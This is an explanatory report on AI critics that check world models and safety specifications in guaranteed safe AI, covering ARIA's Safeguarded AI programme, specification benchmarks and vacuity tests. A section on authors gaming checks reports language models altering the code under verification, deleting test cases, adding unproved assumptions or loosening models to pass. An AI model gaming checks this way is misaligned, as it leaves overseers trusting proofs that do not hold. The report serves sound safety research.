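# AI critics of world models and safety specifications

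## What are a world model and a safety specification, and why set AI critics on them?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers try to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. Each proof relies on a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable. Even a valid proof can mislead if the world model is inaccurate or the specification permits unacceptable effects. Researchers increasingly have AI systems write both the world model and the specification. An AI critic is a separate AI system that looks for flaws in them before anyone relies on the proof.

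### The parts of a guarantee

The framework comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which criticizes testing as a basis for trust. Testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release. Good test results also depend on unstated assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. They might drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

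The proposed alternative has three components. The world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output. Without it, a developer can prove things only about how outputs relate to inputs, but most of what people mean by safety has to do with outcomes. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, in the world model's terms. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model. At best, it proves that the system does so for every input, or it gives a firm upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker result, an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as computing time grows.

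The example from here on is an invented driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk. An AI system writes the world model, which covers the layout of the aisles, the vehicle's weight, speed, sensor delay and braking strength, and the movements of the workers. Nobody can predict exactly where a worker will step, so the framework allows a model to include a set of possible human behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification against each one. In this model, a worker can step out of any aisle at any moment, at up to a brisk walking pace. The specification is that the chance of hitting a person must be at most 1 in 10,000 per trip, and the verifier returns a proof that the vehicle meets it. One line of the world model fixes the friction between tyre and floor at the value for dry concrete.

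### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that if the warehouse behaves as the model describes, the chance of a collision is at most 1 in 10,000. It doesn't show that the warehouse behaves that way. Stopping distance is inversely proportional to friction, so the vehicle needs twice the distance to stop on a wet floor with half the grip. Suppose the floor is wet on one trip in 100, and the chance of hitting someone on those trips is 1 in 100. The overall chance per trip can then be as high as 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2 in 10,000, which is twice the proved limit even though every step of the proof is correct.

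Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this kind of doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably satisfies the specification over n steps of the model, then the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a trip of 200 steps, with ε at 1 in 10,000, this is about 0.98. The guarantee would not cover the other 2 per cent or so of trips, which is 200 times the risk that the warehouse specification allows. The proof also doesn't supply a value for ε, so someone has to get one by examining the model.

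The specification can be wrong even when the model is right. If it defines "hitting a person" as contact between a person and the body of the vehicle, a pallet that slides off and breaks a worker's foot does not count.

The verifier is much easier to trust than the world model or the specification. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one, so people don't need to understand the AI system or the proof. There is no comparable short program for deciding whether a friction value suits a particular floor, or whether a formula captures what people mean by harm. As proof-checking gets easier and more reliable, the remaining doubts are increasingly about the world model and the specification.

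Dalrymple and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when a strong optimiser optimises against it. The same reasoning applies to errors in the world model. If engineers train the vehicle to finish trips as fast as the proof permits, it will learn to brake as late as the model allows, using up the margin that would have protected people on a wet floor.

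Sceptics may object that the world is too complicated to model adequately. The framework's defenders answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be false. A world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". This does not show that anyone can write a good enough model of, say, an economy, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. But explicit assumptions are a good reason to expect criticism to be worthwhile, because a critic can point to a friction value in a written model, while the same assumption goes unstated in a million miles of test driving.

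### Where AI-written documents fall

The framework ranks ways of producing each document by how much safety they would give if they worked. World models run from Level 0 to Level 5:

- Level 0 has no model, and the assumptions stay implicit in the training data.
- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which developers can test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular models made by humans.
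- Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts in the field have audited in full.
- Level 4 adds a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of fundamental physics.
- Level 5 drops the model altogether and demands that the specification hold in every possible world.

A language model can write a world model as a probabilistic program, meaning code that represents chance events explicitly. Dalrymple and colleagues place such a world model at "Level 2, 3 or possibly 4", depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Two identical programs could therefore be at different levels if experts had audited only one of them.

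The scale for specifications runs from Level 0 to Level 7. Level 0 is no specification, Level 1 is a pool of human judges, and Level 2 is a set of natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 is a hand-written formal specification of a few tractable properties. Level 4 is written in logic but leaves some human concepts to neural networks. Level 5 is an AI-written specification in which humans have audited every part. Level 6 is a hand-written specification of comprehensive safety properties. Level 7 is an ideal, a complete encoding of everything that humans might want in all contexts.

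The ranking of AI-written work thus depends heavily on human auditors, and auditing is slow. Dalrymple and colleagues devote one sentence to how AI might help, saying that it could suggest new specifications, critique proposed ones, or generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. They describe no method or experiment, and the sentence doesn't cover world models.

The last of those suggestions is more practical than it may sound. Suppose one candidate specification for the warehouse forbids all contact with people, and another forbids only contact above half a metre per second. Few managers could compare the two formulas. But any of them could tell which verdict is right if they were shown a case in which the vehicle creeps forward and brushes a worker's sleeve, which the stricter rule rejects and the looser one accepts.

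### The ARIA programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into a programme based on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI. Both people who have directed the programme, David Dalrymple and then Nora Ammann, co-wrote the framework paper, so ARIA's support is not an independent endorsement of the framework.

Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set out the original plan, which was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI-based safeguard that would let an autonomous AI system operate only within agreed specifications. World models were to serve as the "root of trust" for certification, so teams of humans had to audit them. AI "copilots" would help write the models under expert supervision. The plan's list of tasks for specially trained AI systems included structured discussion of a model's components, somewhat like code review, "with humans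 or potentially with each other". AI systems reviewing each other's world models is very close to the idea of AI critics. In February 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) called for proposals, with £14.2 million for software infrastructure and interfaces. The intended uses included auditing models and updating models and specifications in response to counterexamples.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA abandoned the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities the programme needed would now probably arrive "by default". ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work into tools. The cancelled work included AI review of model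 components, so the programme now in effect relies on general-purpose AI systems for any critics.

ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications in physical settings such as energy grids and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds the political reason that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The agency is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to the programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. On its page inviting applications, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A central partner then red-teams each verified system, attacking it to find weaknesses.

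This method is easier to apply to software than to a warehouse, because the world model is short and the domain is well understood. In the framework's own example, an AI system translates a program from one language to another, and the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and an account of what an attacker can and cannot do. Even so, attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. Success in software would be weak evidence that the same methods work in a warehouse with wet floors and hurried workers.

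In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans need to audit carefully. One of the programme's aims is to help human auditors by surfacing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, leaving the final judgement to people. The case for using AI in this search is that, according to Ammann, AI systems now produce code and models faster than auditing routines designed for human authors can handle. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and no results have been reported for this aim so far.

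### Author, critic and judge

The author and the critic are recurring roles in work on AI critique. The author is whoever wrote the document under review, which in the warehouse example is the AI system that wrote the world model. The critic is another AI system that searches the model and the specification for flaws. It might object that rain blows in at the loading bay and attach a witness, meaning evidence that others can check. Here the witness could be a trip in which the vehicle brakes on a wet patch and fails to stop in time.

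The judge, which could be a safety engineer, a computer program or another AI system, decides whether the objection stands. A program that only replayed the trip inside the author's model would reject the objection, because that model has a single friction value, at which the vehicle stops in time. Someone has to check whether the real floor gets wet. If it does, the author adds the floor's condition to the model and the verifier starts again. The old proof may no longer hold until engineers lower the vehicle's speed.

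Precision and recall measure how well a critic performs. Precision is the share of its objections that identify real flaws, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it finds. Suppose the warehouse documents contain ten real flaws, and the critic raises twelve objections, six of which identify different real flaws. Its precision is 6/12, or 50 per cent, and its recall is 6/10, or 60 per cent. The six false alarms waste the engineer's time. The four missed flaws are still in the documents when the vehicle goes into service, even though the proof is valid.

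A critic can raise its recall by objecting to almost everything, but that would overwhelm the judge with false objections, so neither recall nor precision is very informative on its own. Precision is easier to measure, because the judge only has to check each of the critic's objections, though the result is only as reliable as the judge. Recall depends on the total number of real flaws, which nobody knows for a model in actual use. To measure it, researchers have to plant flaws themselves or use documents whose faults experts have already found.

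## What counts as a flaw, and how can a judge check one?

A valid proof shows that the vehicle meets the specification inside the world model, so a critic gains nothing by searching the model for a violation. The critic has to challenge two claims that the verifier doesn't check: that the model covers everything relevant that can happen in the warehouse, and that the specification correctly separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. These claims can be wrong in six main ways.

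| Flaw | Warehouse example | Witness | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assumption | The model caps workers' speed at a brisk walk, but some run | Footage of a worker running | Measure the speed |
| Omitted variable | The model has no variable for the floor's condition | Trips that the model treats as alike, with very different stopping distances | Compare logs or repeat braking tests |
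| Unsound specification | Only contact with the vehicle's body counts as hitting a person | A trip that the specification accepts, in which a falling pallet breaks a foot | Run the specification on the trip, then decide whether the outcome is acceptable |
| Incomplete specification | The vehicle must stop if anyone is within two metres, even behind a steel barrier | A harmless trip that the specification rejects | The same |
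| Vacuous satisfaction | "Brake when a person is detected", with a sensor that never detects anyone | A proof that the sensor never detects anyone in the model | Run the verifier once more |
| Hazard outside the proof's boundary | The computer that runs the braking software overheats and freezes | A fault record, or only an argument that the fault could happen | Test the hardware or rely on engineering judgement |

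These kinds of flaw can overlap. The friction value for dry concrete is a false assumption on wet days, but correcting it requires a new variable, because no single value is right for both wet and dry floors. A specification can also be both unsound and incomplete. For example, a ban on all contact with the vehicle's body allows the broken foot but forbids a harmless brush against a sleeve.

An incomplete specification may look like a safe mistake, since it errs towards caution. Strictness has the opposite effect in the world model, because each extra assumption about the workers removes some trips, so the proof is easier but covers less.

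### The definition of a valid critique

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, define a valid critique formally. Their problem is how to grade AI systems' answers to mathematics questions when people can no longer check a whole answer. A critique of an answer *a* to a question *q* consists of a claim *c* that something is wrong and a witness *w*. The judge, which they call a verifier, has a fixed budget *B* and returns one of three verdicts:

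Check(*w*; *q*, *a*, *B*) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved}

The critique is valid if the verdict is "upheld". The judge must be sound, meaning it never upholds an invalid witness, but it doesn't have to recognise every valid one. Validity therefore depends on the judge's budget. If a witness takes a week to check, a judge with one hour can't uphold it, even if the flaw is real.

In the warehouse, *q* is what the managers asked for and *a* is the model or specification that the author wrote. There are three types of claim:

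- **Incorrectness:** the answer contains a specific error. The footage of a running worker would support this claim.
- **Ill-posedness:** the question is underspecified, inconsistent or ambiguous in a way that changes the answer. "Don't hit people" leaves open whether a dropped pallet counts, and the witness is a pair of incompatible readings.
- **Obscurity:** the judge can't check the answer within the budget because the author left out or failed to explain an important step or assumption. The witness points to the gap, such as a friction value with no source.

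Obscurity claims suit world models well, because a critic who doesn't know the true value of the friction can still object that nobody measured it. In the benchmark, an upheld obscurity claim counts against the answer, as an error does. An upheld ill-posedness claim cancels the question, and nobody wins. For a specification, the equivalent would be asking the managers what they meant.

Marro and colleagues tried this with eight language models. Panels of AI judges voted on each claim, and people with master's degrees or doctorates decided the cases where the panel disagreed. The panels settled more than nine in ten claims about answers. Including preliminary experiments, people spent about 90 hours on 186 claims, or roughly half an hour per claim. The ranking of the models hardly changed when GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than most of those under test, replaced the human judges, but people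 had decided only 61 claims in the main study and the ranking drew on 1,897 outcomes, so their verdicts could have had little influence on it. The models also tended to agree with the individual human verdicts, which is better evidence that a model could replace the human judges.

Flaws are relatively easy to check in mathematics, which Marro and colleagues call a "witness-admitting" domain, meaning that a judge can confirm an error from a short excerpt of the answer. They warn against extending the method to subjects where correctness is contested.

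### Why one counterexample is enough

A universal claim covers every case, so a single exception refutes it. "No worker moves faster than a brisk walk" could be true of a million hours of footage, and ten more seconds could still refute it. The critic may have to search for a long time to find an exception, but the judge only has to look at it, without trusting the critic or repeating the search.

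A program can do part of the judging. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) checks specifications of Java programs by fixing one input and one output, then attempting to prove that the specification accepts the case and, separately, that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds within five minutes, the case stays undecided and doesn't count against the specification. (The paper uses "incomplete" for a specification that accepts wrong outputs, which this report calls "unsound".) The right answers come from a working program's test cases. The warehouse has no such program, so a computer can confirm that the specification accepts the trip with the broken foot, but somebody has to decide that it shouldn't.

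Witnesses of this sort can reveal errors that AI reviewers miss. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) checked mathematical statements that AI systems had translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. According to one statement, the sum of the first *n* terms of a function's power series, divided by the function's value at zero, differs from 1 by at most *C*|*z*|ⁿ, with the same constant *C* for every *n* and every point *z* in the unit disc. All the AI reviewers accepted the translation, which was faithful to the original, but a numerical check found that the statement fails for the function e^z. The first two terms of its series add up to 1 + *z*, which differs from 1 by |*z*|. The statement therefore requires |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|², or *C* ≥ 1/|*z*|, which no fixed *C* can satisfy as *z* approaches zero.

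The numerical check flagged 41 statements that were labelled correct in this dataset, and all 41 had real defects. Half of the AI reviewers' 50 objections to such statements were false alarms. But the numerical check covers fewer kinds of statements, because it only works on those a computer can evaluate, and it can miss errors at points it doesn't sample.

The advantage also depends on the logical form of the claim. The function e^z is a single counterexample, but the judge still needs a line of algebra to see that no value of *C* works. Claims about probability are harder to refute. The warehouse specification allows a collision on 1 trip in 10,000, so one collision proves little. A vehicle exactly at the limit would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision in 10,000 trips. Over 100,000 trips it would average ten collisions and would reach 20 or more only about 0.3 per cent of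 the time, so 20 collisions would be strong evidence that the vehicle exceeded the limit. Because nobody should run that test on real workers, a critic would do better to attack the assumptions behind the claimed collision rate, some of which are universal claims that one observation can refute.

An omitted variable falls between these cases. Two trips with the same speed and load might have different stopping distances by chance, so the judge needs enough trips for a statistical test. Braking tests on a wet floor would settle the matter sooner, but someone must first suspect that water affects stopping distance.

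### Vacuous specifications

A program can check for a vacuous specification more completely than for any other flaw. The rule "brake when a person is detected" applies only when the sensor detects someone. If a coding error in the world model leaves the sensor's output stuck at "no person", the vehicle satisfies the rule on every trip, whether or not it brakes.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) describes the standard test. A rule is vacuous in one of its parts if the rule stays true whatever formula replaces that part. When the part occurs only once, testing a single replacement is enough. Here the verifier replaces "brake" with something impossible, giving "whenever the sensor detects a person, the impossible happens". This new rule can hold only if the sensor never detects a person. If the verifier proves it, the original rule was vacuous. If the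 verifier finds a counterexample, it is a trip on which the sensor detects someone and the vehicle brakes. *LASA* (2025) explains that the literature calls this an "interesting witness". An author can use it to answer the objection.

Vacuous passes are common. Researchers at IBM reported in 1997 that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment. Later experience was more mixed. *Vacuity in practice* notes that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* reports that users find some of them meaningless. For example, a rule about slowing down in the cold store passes vacuously in a warehouse without one, and nobody needs to fix it. The test takes little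 work to run, but someone still has to read the results to find the passes that matter.

Contradictory assumptions are a more thorough kind of vacuity, since anything follows from a contradiction. If one line of the warehouse model makes the sensor delay at least 80 milliseconds and another makes it at most 50, the verifier can prove both that the vehicle is safe and that it isn't. Mei and Douglas found a case in an AI-written statement about the zeros of a function (the points where it equals zero). The source listed the zeros in order of distance from the origin, but the AI system's statement assumed a list ordered by their real parts. No such list exists, because there are zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to zero, so none can come first. Every AI reviewer accepted the statement, and Lean accepted its proof. Mei and Douglas caught the error by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless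 placeholder and finding that Lean still accepted the proof.

Selecting specifications by whether they pass a verifier makes this worse. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 specifications that had passed, and 22.7 per cent had no condition on the program's output. The older tool Houdini had the highest pass rate. It starts with many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. But the verifier never refutes an assumption about the input, so contradictory assumptions remain. Among Houdini's passing specifications that did have a condition on the output, 90.7 per cent had assumptions that excluded every valid input.

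Commercial verification tools routinely include vacuity checks. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), there is no equivalent for the hand-written tests that developers use to decide whether an AI agent has finished its work.

### When two readings disagree

A specification can be consistent and non-vacuous but still mean something different from what people wanted. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between an informal request and a program's precise behaviour the "intent gap", and lists among the open problems how to measure whether a specification is right. A proof does not reveal this gap. In the test problems of *AuXSpec* (2026), 9 of 14 specification errors were found only after a theorem had been proved about the wrong statement.

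*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) distinguishes conformance from fidelity. Conformance is whether a system satisfies a formal reading of a requirement, which verification tools can decide. Fidelity is whether that reading means the same as the original words. No procedure can decide fidelity, but it can be refuted. Two AI systems translate the same requirement independently, and a program searches for a case that one translation accepts and the other rejects. Such a case proves that at least one translation is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

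In tests on four hardware designs, all 45 disagreements between the translators involved real errors. The translators agreed 11 times and were wrong twice, when both misread the same ambiguous sentence. A judge should therefore treat disagreement as strong evidence of an error, and agreement as only weak evidence that the translations are correct.

Only the person who made the request can settle some disputes. One of Shashank's examples is an online shop where orders of $50 or more ship free and adding items must never lower the total charge. A basket worth $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, while one worth $50.00 costs $50.00, so the two rules conflict. A computer can find the two baskets, but the shop has to decide which rule to relax. The number of questions can grow quickly. An automated review of a small gift-card program certified seven requirements and left 24 questions for the program's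 author.

### Could it happen, and would it matter?

Shashank lists eight ways in which a valid proof can certify a requirement falsely, and a program can supply conclusive evidence for all except infidelity. For the other seven, everything the program compares is on file, including the system, the formal readings and the list of inputs and outputs. Infidelity has to be checked against something that isn't on file, such as a real warehouse floor. In the hardware study, the instructions for a data queue said that the sender should not add items when the queue was full, and one AI translator turned this rule into an assumption about the world, that the sender never would. The automatic check on assumptions did not flag it, because a sender can always hold back. Two other checks did reveal problems with this translator's rules. A vacuity test found two of them vacuous, and a comparison with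 the second translation showed that all of them were weaker.

The warehouse equivalent is a sign that tells workers to keep out of the vehicle lanes. If the model assumes that workers obey it, the model leaves out the most dangerous trips. A critic can describe a trip in which a worker takes a short cut through the lanes, but if nobody has recorded one, the judge has to estimate how likely it is. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that assumptions may hold only part of the time. They want the model to state where each assumption applies, and people or software to check that it holds while the system runs. A camera over the lanes could supply the missing evidence, though possibly not in time to protect the first worker who takes a short cut.

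Hazards outside the proof's boundary are harder still, because they can involve components that the proof takes for granted. kirandcodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a Claude agent set to attack a file-compression program written in Lean. A theorem guaranteed that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte would return the original. Across 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on. It also found a separate way to make the program stop working, which the post, as quoted by jmason.ie (2026), attributes to a missing specification. Both bugs had witnesses that a judge could replay by running the real program. A critic who suspects that the vehicle's computer will overheat in August has no such witness until someone tests the computer in heat.

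Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification". An effect missing from the specification can therefore be missing from the model too. If the specification mentions only collisions, the model doesn't have to include battery fires, and it meets the requirement even if the vehicle burns down the warehouse. A critic who raises the risk of fire has to argue that the specification should cover it.

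That is partly a question of values, which no witness can settle. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is a vague term with disputed edge cases, and people may disagree about whether a bruise or a bad fright counts. The permitted risk raises the same difficulty. At 300 trips a day, a vehicle that only just meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 would hit someone about once every 33 days. A judge can check a critic's arithmetic on this in seconds, but whether one collision a month is tolerable depends on how badly people would be hurt and who bears the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally set such limits, which would give the workers a say as well as the safety engineer.

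## How do critics find errors in a formal specification?

The most direct method is to run the specification on cases whose correct verdict is already known. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small search task. Given a sorted list of whole numbers and a number *k*, a program must return the leftmost position of *k*, counting from zero, or −1 if *k* isn't in the list. The specification has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each valid input. Either part can accept too much or too little, so there are four possible errors, each exposed by one well-chosen case.

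| Error | What the author wrote | Case that exposes it | Effect on a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete precondition | Each number must be larger than the one before | Rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The proof doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers |
| Unsound precondition | The list must have the stated length | Accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 | A correct program may fail, because it now has to handle unsorted lists |
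| Incomplete postcondition | The output must be a position where *k* occurs | Rejects −1 when *k* is 24 and the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A correct program fails |
| Unsound postcondition | The output may be any position where *k* occurs, or −1 if there is none | Accepts position 3 when *k* is 20, although the leftmost 20 is at position 1 | A wrong program can pass |

The dangerous errors are the incomplete precondition and the unsound postcondition, because both allow a valid proof for a program that fails in use. The other two errors waste effort but don't lead to a faulty program being certified. A precondition is much like a world model, since each describes the situations the system must handle. Assuming that a list has no repeated numbers is the same kind of mistake as assuming that nobody runs in a warehouse.

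### Cases from human attackers

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark of 581 such tasks from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. An AI agent reads a problem and writes the precondition and postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. For each case, the evaluator first has Verus try to prove either that the specification accepts the case or that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator translates the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it. The specification passes only if it correctly accepts or rejects every case.

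Codeforces' official tests pair valid inputs with correct outputs, so they can only show that a specification rejects too much. Cases that a specification should reject are harder to find. Agarwal and colleagues took them mainly from "hacks", which are inputs that one competitor proposes to break another's program after it has passed the official tests. If the site refuses the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the input is valid and the program gives a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer. The average problem had 76 cases to reject and 158 to accept.

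The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 77.8 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 57.8 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.1 per cent, and three open-weight models solved between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent. The models date from the first half of 2026 and had a budget of $2.50 per task, so their scores are weak evidence of the best that AI can do now. The effect of the attackers' cases is more likely to hold for newer models. If the specifications had been tested only on cases they should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent, and almost 19 points of that score would have come from specifications that also accepted things they shouldn't.

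Some of these errors look like the result of leaving a specification half-finished. One problem is to find pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers were not both even, which allows 3 and 6. Another is to find the best rectangle that a set of sticks can form. The same model wrote a formula for comparing two rectangles but never used it, so its specification accepted any rectangle the sticks could form. A third problem guarantees that all but one of the given rectangles share a common point. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini left out this guarantee, although a proof that a program is correct would need it.

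Difficulty with the underlying problem explains only some of the failures. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems where it had written a faulty specification and each input had only one right answer.

Reading a specification is a weaker check than running it. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications from the problem text and a few sample cases, it accepted 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test. Its recall in finding faulty specifications was therefore 74 per cent, and its precision was 85 per cent. The true precision may be higher, since some of the 26 could contain errors that the tests missed. A different model, which hadn't written the specifications, might also do better.

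Most of the specifications that failed the tests would have failed within the first few dozen cases, which suggests that more cases of the same sort would catch few additional errors. But that calculation includes only errors that at least one test caught, so it can't show how many the tests missed.

### Changing correct outputs

Few specifications have many competitors trying to break them, so Spec-Harness, a tool by Misu and colleagues that checks specifications of Java programs one case at a time, makes its own wrong answers by altering right ones. It runs a working program on an input and records the output. If the output is 7, the tool tests whether the postcondition also accepts nearby values such as 6, 8, 5 and 9, or zero. A good postcondition accepts the original output and rejects the altered values.

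Of 14,934 specifications that had already passed a verifier, 65.2 per cent accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs. Only 40.1 per cent rejected at least three-quarters of the altered outputs, and 35.6 per cent did both. Some of the worst came from Daikon, an older tool that infers specifications by watching a program run. Its typical postcondition for an absolute-value function was true but permitted almost any bug: if the input is one of three values seen before, the output is one of three values seen before.

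Spec-Harness also scores the precondition separately, so an author can see which part to change and in which direction. Misu and colleagues gave three coding agents these scores as they worked, then tested the results on cases the agents hadn't seen. The share of adequate postconditions from OpenAI's Codex rose from 60 to 75 per cent on one set of tasks, and from 25 to 41 per cent on a harder set. The other agents' gains were smaller, and most could have been due to chance. Stronger specifications were also harder to prove. On the harder set, the share of Claude Code's specifications that the verifier accepted fell from 68 to 45 per cent.

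Altering outputs works best when each input has one right answer. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the search task in which any position of *k* is a correct answer. For the list 1, 4, 4, 6 and *k* = 4, both 1 and 2 are correct, so a tool that changed 1 to 2 and expected a rejection would wrongly flag a good specification. The same problem arises with warehouse trips. If a vehicle stops safely two metres from a worker, moving the stopping point by ten centimetres gives another safe trip, so someone has to decide which stopping points are unsafe.

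The method also assumes that the program supplying the answers is correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* They gave three language models written requirements, each with a C program that might not meet it, and asked for specifications. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 did not meet their requirements, so they should fail verification against a faithful specification.

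Each model produced a specification that counted as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. This is probably an underestimate, because the automatic method couldn't classify many of the more complicated specifications. In a sample of 50 from GPT-5.5, people judged 15 faithful, and the automatic method found seven.

Across the three models, 185 specifications let a wrong program pass. Wang and colleagues classed 74 of them as too weak to expose the bug and 111 as "misled", meaning the model had written the program's mistake into the specification. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three, produced 33 of the 185, and 27 of those were misled. Repeated repair with feedback from the verifier helped the other two models overall. But GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications peaked after one round and then fell, which suggests that later repairs made some specifications more like the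 faulty code.

A critic needs cases that don't come from the system under review. Suppose the managers asked for a two-metre gap between vehicles and people, but the existing vehicles' software keeps only one metre. An author who learned from those vehicles' logs could easily write one metre into the specification, which would then pass every test drawn from the same logs.

### Comparing rival specifications

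Without prepared answers, a critic can compare two specifications of the same request, as Shashank did with hardware designs, and look for a case where they differ. In the search task, one specification might allow any position of *k* while another requires the leftmost. If *k* is 20 and the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first would accept position 3 and the second would reject it.

Agarwal and colleagues didn't test whether comparing attempts exposes errors, but their results suggest how often it could. They ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on each of the 581 problems. All three attempts succeeded on 202 problems and at least one succeeded on 439, so 237 problems (41 per cent) had at least one correct and one faulty attempt. Whenever the faulty attempt compiled, it disagreed with the correct one on at least one case. All three attempts failed on the remaining 142 problems, where a comparison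 would have helped only if they failed in different ways.

Using different models may reduce shared failures. Gemini, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude between them solved 486 problems, so all three failed on only 95. Some of that improvement comes from Gemini being the strongest model, and the figures don't show how much comes from the models making different mistakes.

### Authors who adjust the specification to pass

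An author can try to game any check that a critic uses. Misu and colleagues found that for 5.6 per cent of the specifications that passed, the language model had changed the program itself, usually its main code, so the verifier had not checked the original program. Faria and colleagues had to guard against models that deleted the test cases or added unproved assumptions.

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write models of real software, such as databases that run on several servers. The agents also write invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state the software can reach. To test a model, the system records what the real software does and checks that the model allows each recorded sequence of events. Agents can pass this test by loosening the model until it allows nearly anything.

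One example involves Raft, a protocol that keeps identical copies of a log on several servers. A leader sends new entries to the other servers, which add them to their copies. An agent made a model of Raft match every recording by having a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived from the leader. But in this model, a delayed message could delete an entry that the servers had already agreed was final. The correct repair was to overwrite only entries that conflict with the leader's.

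Specula caught this with a second check, which detects a model that allows too much. A program called a model checker explores the states that the model can reach and looks for one that violates an invariant. Here it found two servers with different entries at a position that both considered final. This check complements the recordings, which expose a model that allows too little.

An agent could still get rid of a reported violation by weakening the invariant, and sometimes that is the right thing to do. Raft normally treats an entry as final only after most servers have saved it to disk. MongoDB, a widely used database, can by design relax this rule to gain speed, so checking it against the textbook invariant would flag a bug where there is none. Specula lets agents change an invariant only if they cite evidence in the code, its documentation or its history. The agents themselves judge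 whether the evidence justifies the change, so this is a weaker safeguard than the model checker.

The last check is to reproduce each violation in the real software by forcing events to happen in the same order. Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68. Reproducing violations protects strongly against false alarms, but it can't reveal a bug in behaviour that the model leaves out. Nobody knows how many bugs Specula missed.

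An author rewarded for a successful safety proof would instead gain by making the world model allow fewer possibilities, for instance by assuming that workers never run. Recordings from the real warehouse are then the more important check.

### Attacks beyond the specification

A critic can also ignore the specification and attack the finished program. The compression program mentioned earlier, lean-zip, is a good test because ten AI agents had written it and proved it correct in Lean. For the post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger at kirancodes.me removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. It also wrote 48 files by hand,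 modelled on known attacks against similar software.

Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours, and four inputs crashed the program. Both flaws that the agent found lay outside the verified code.

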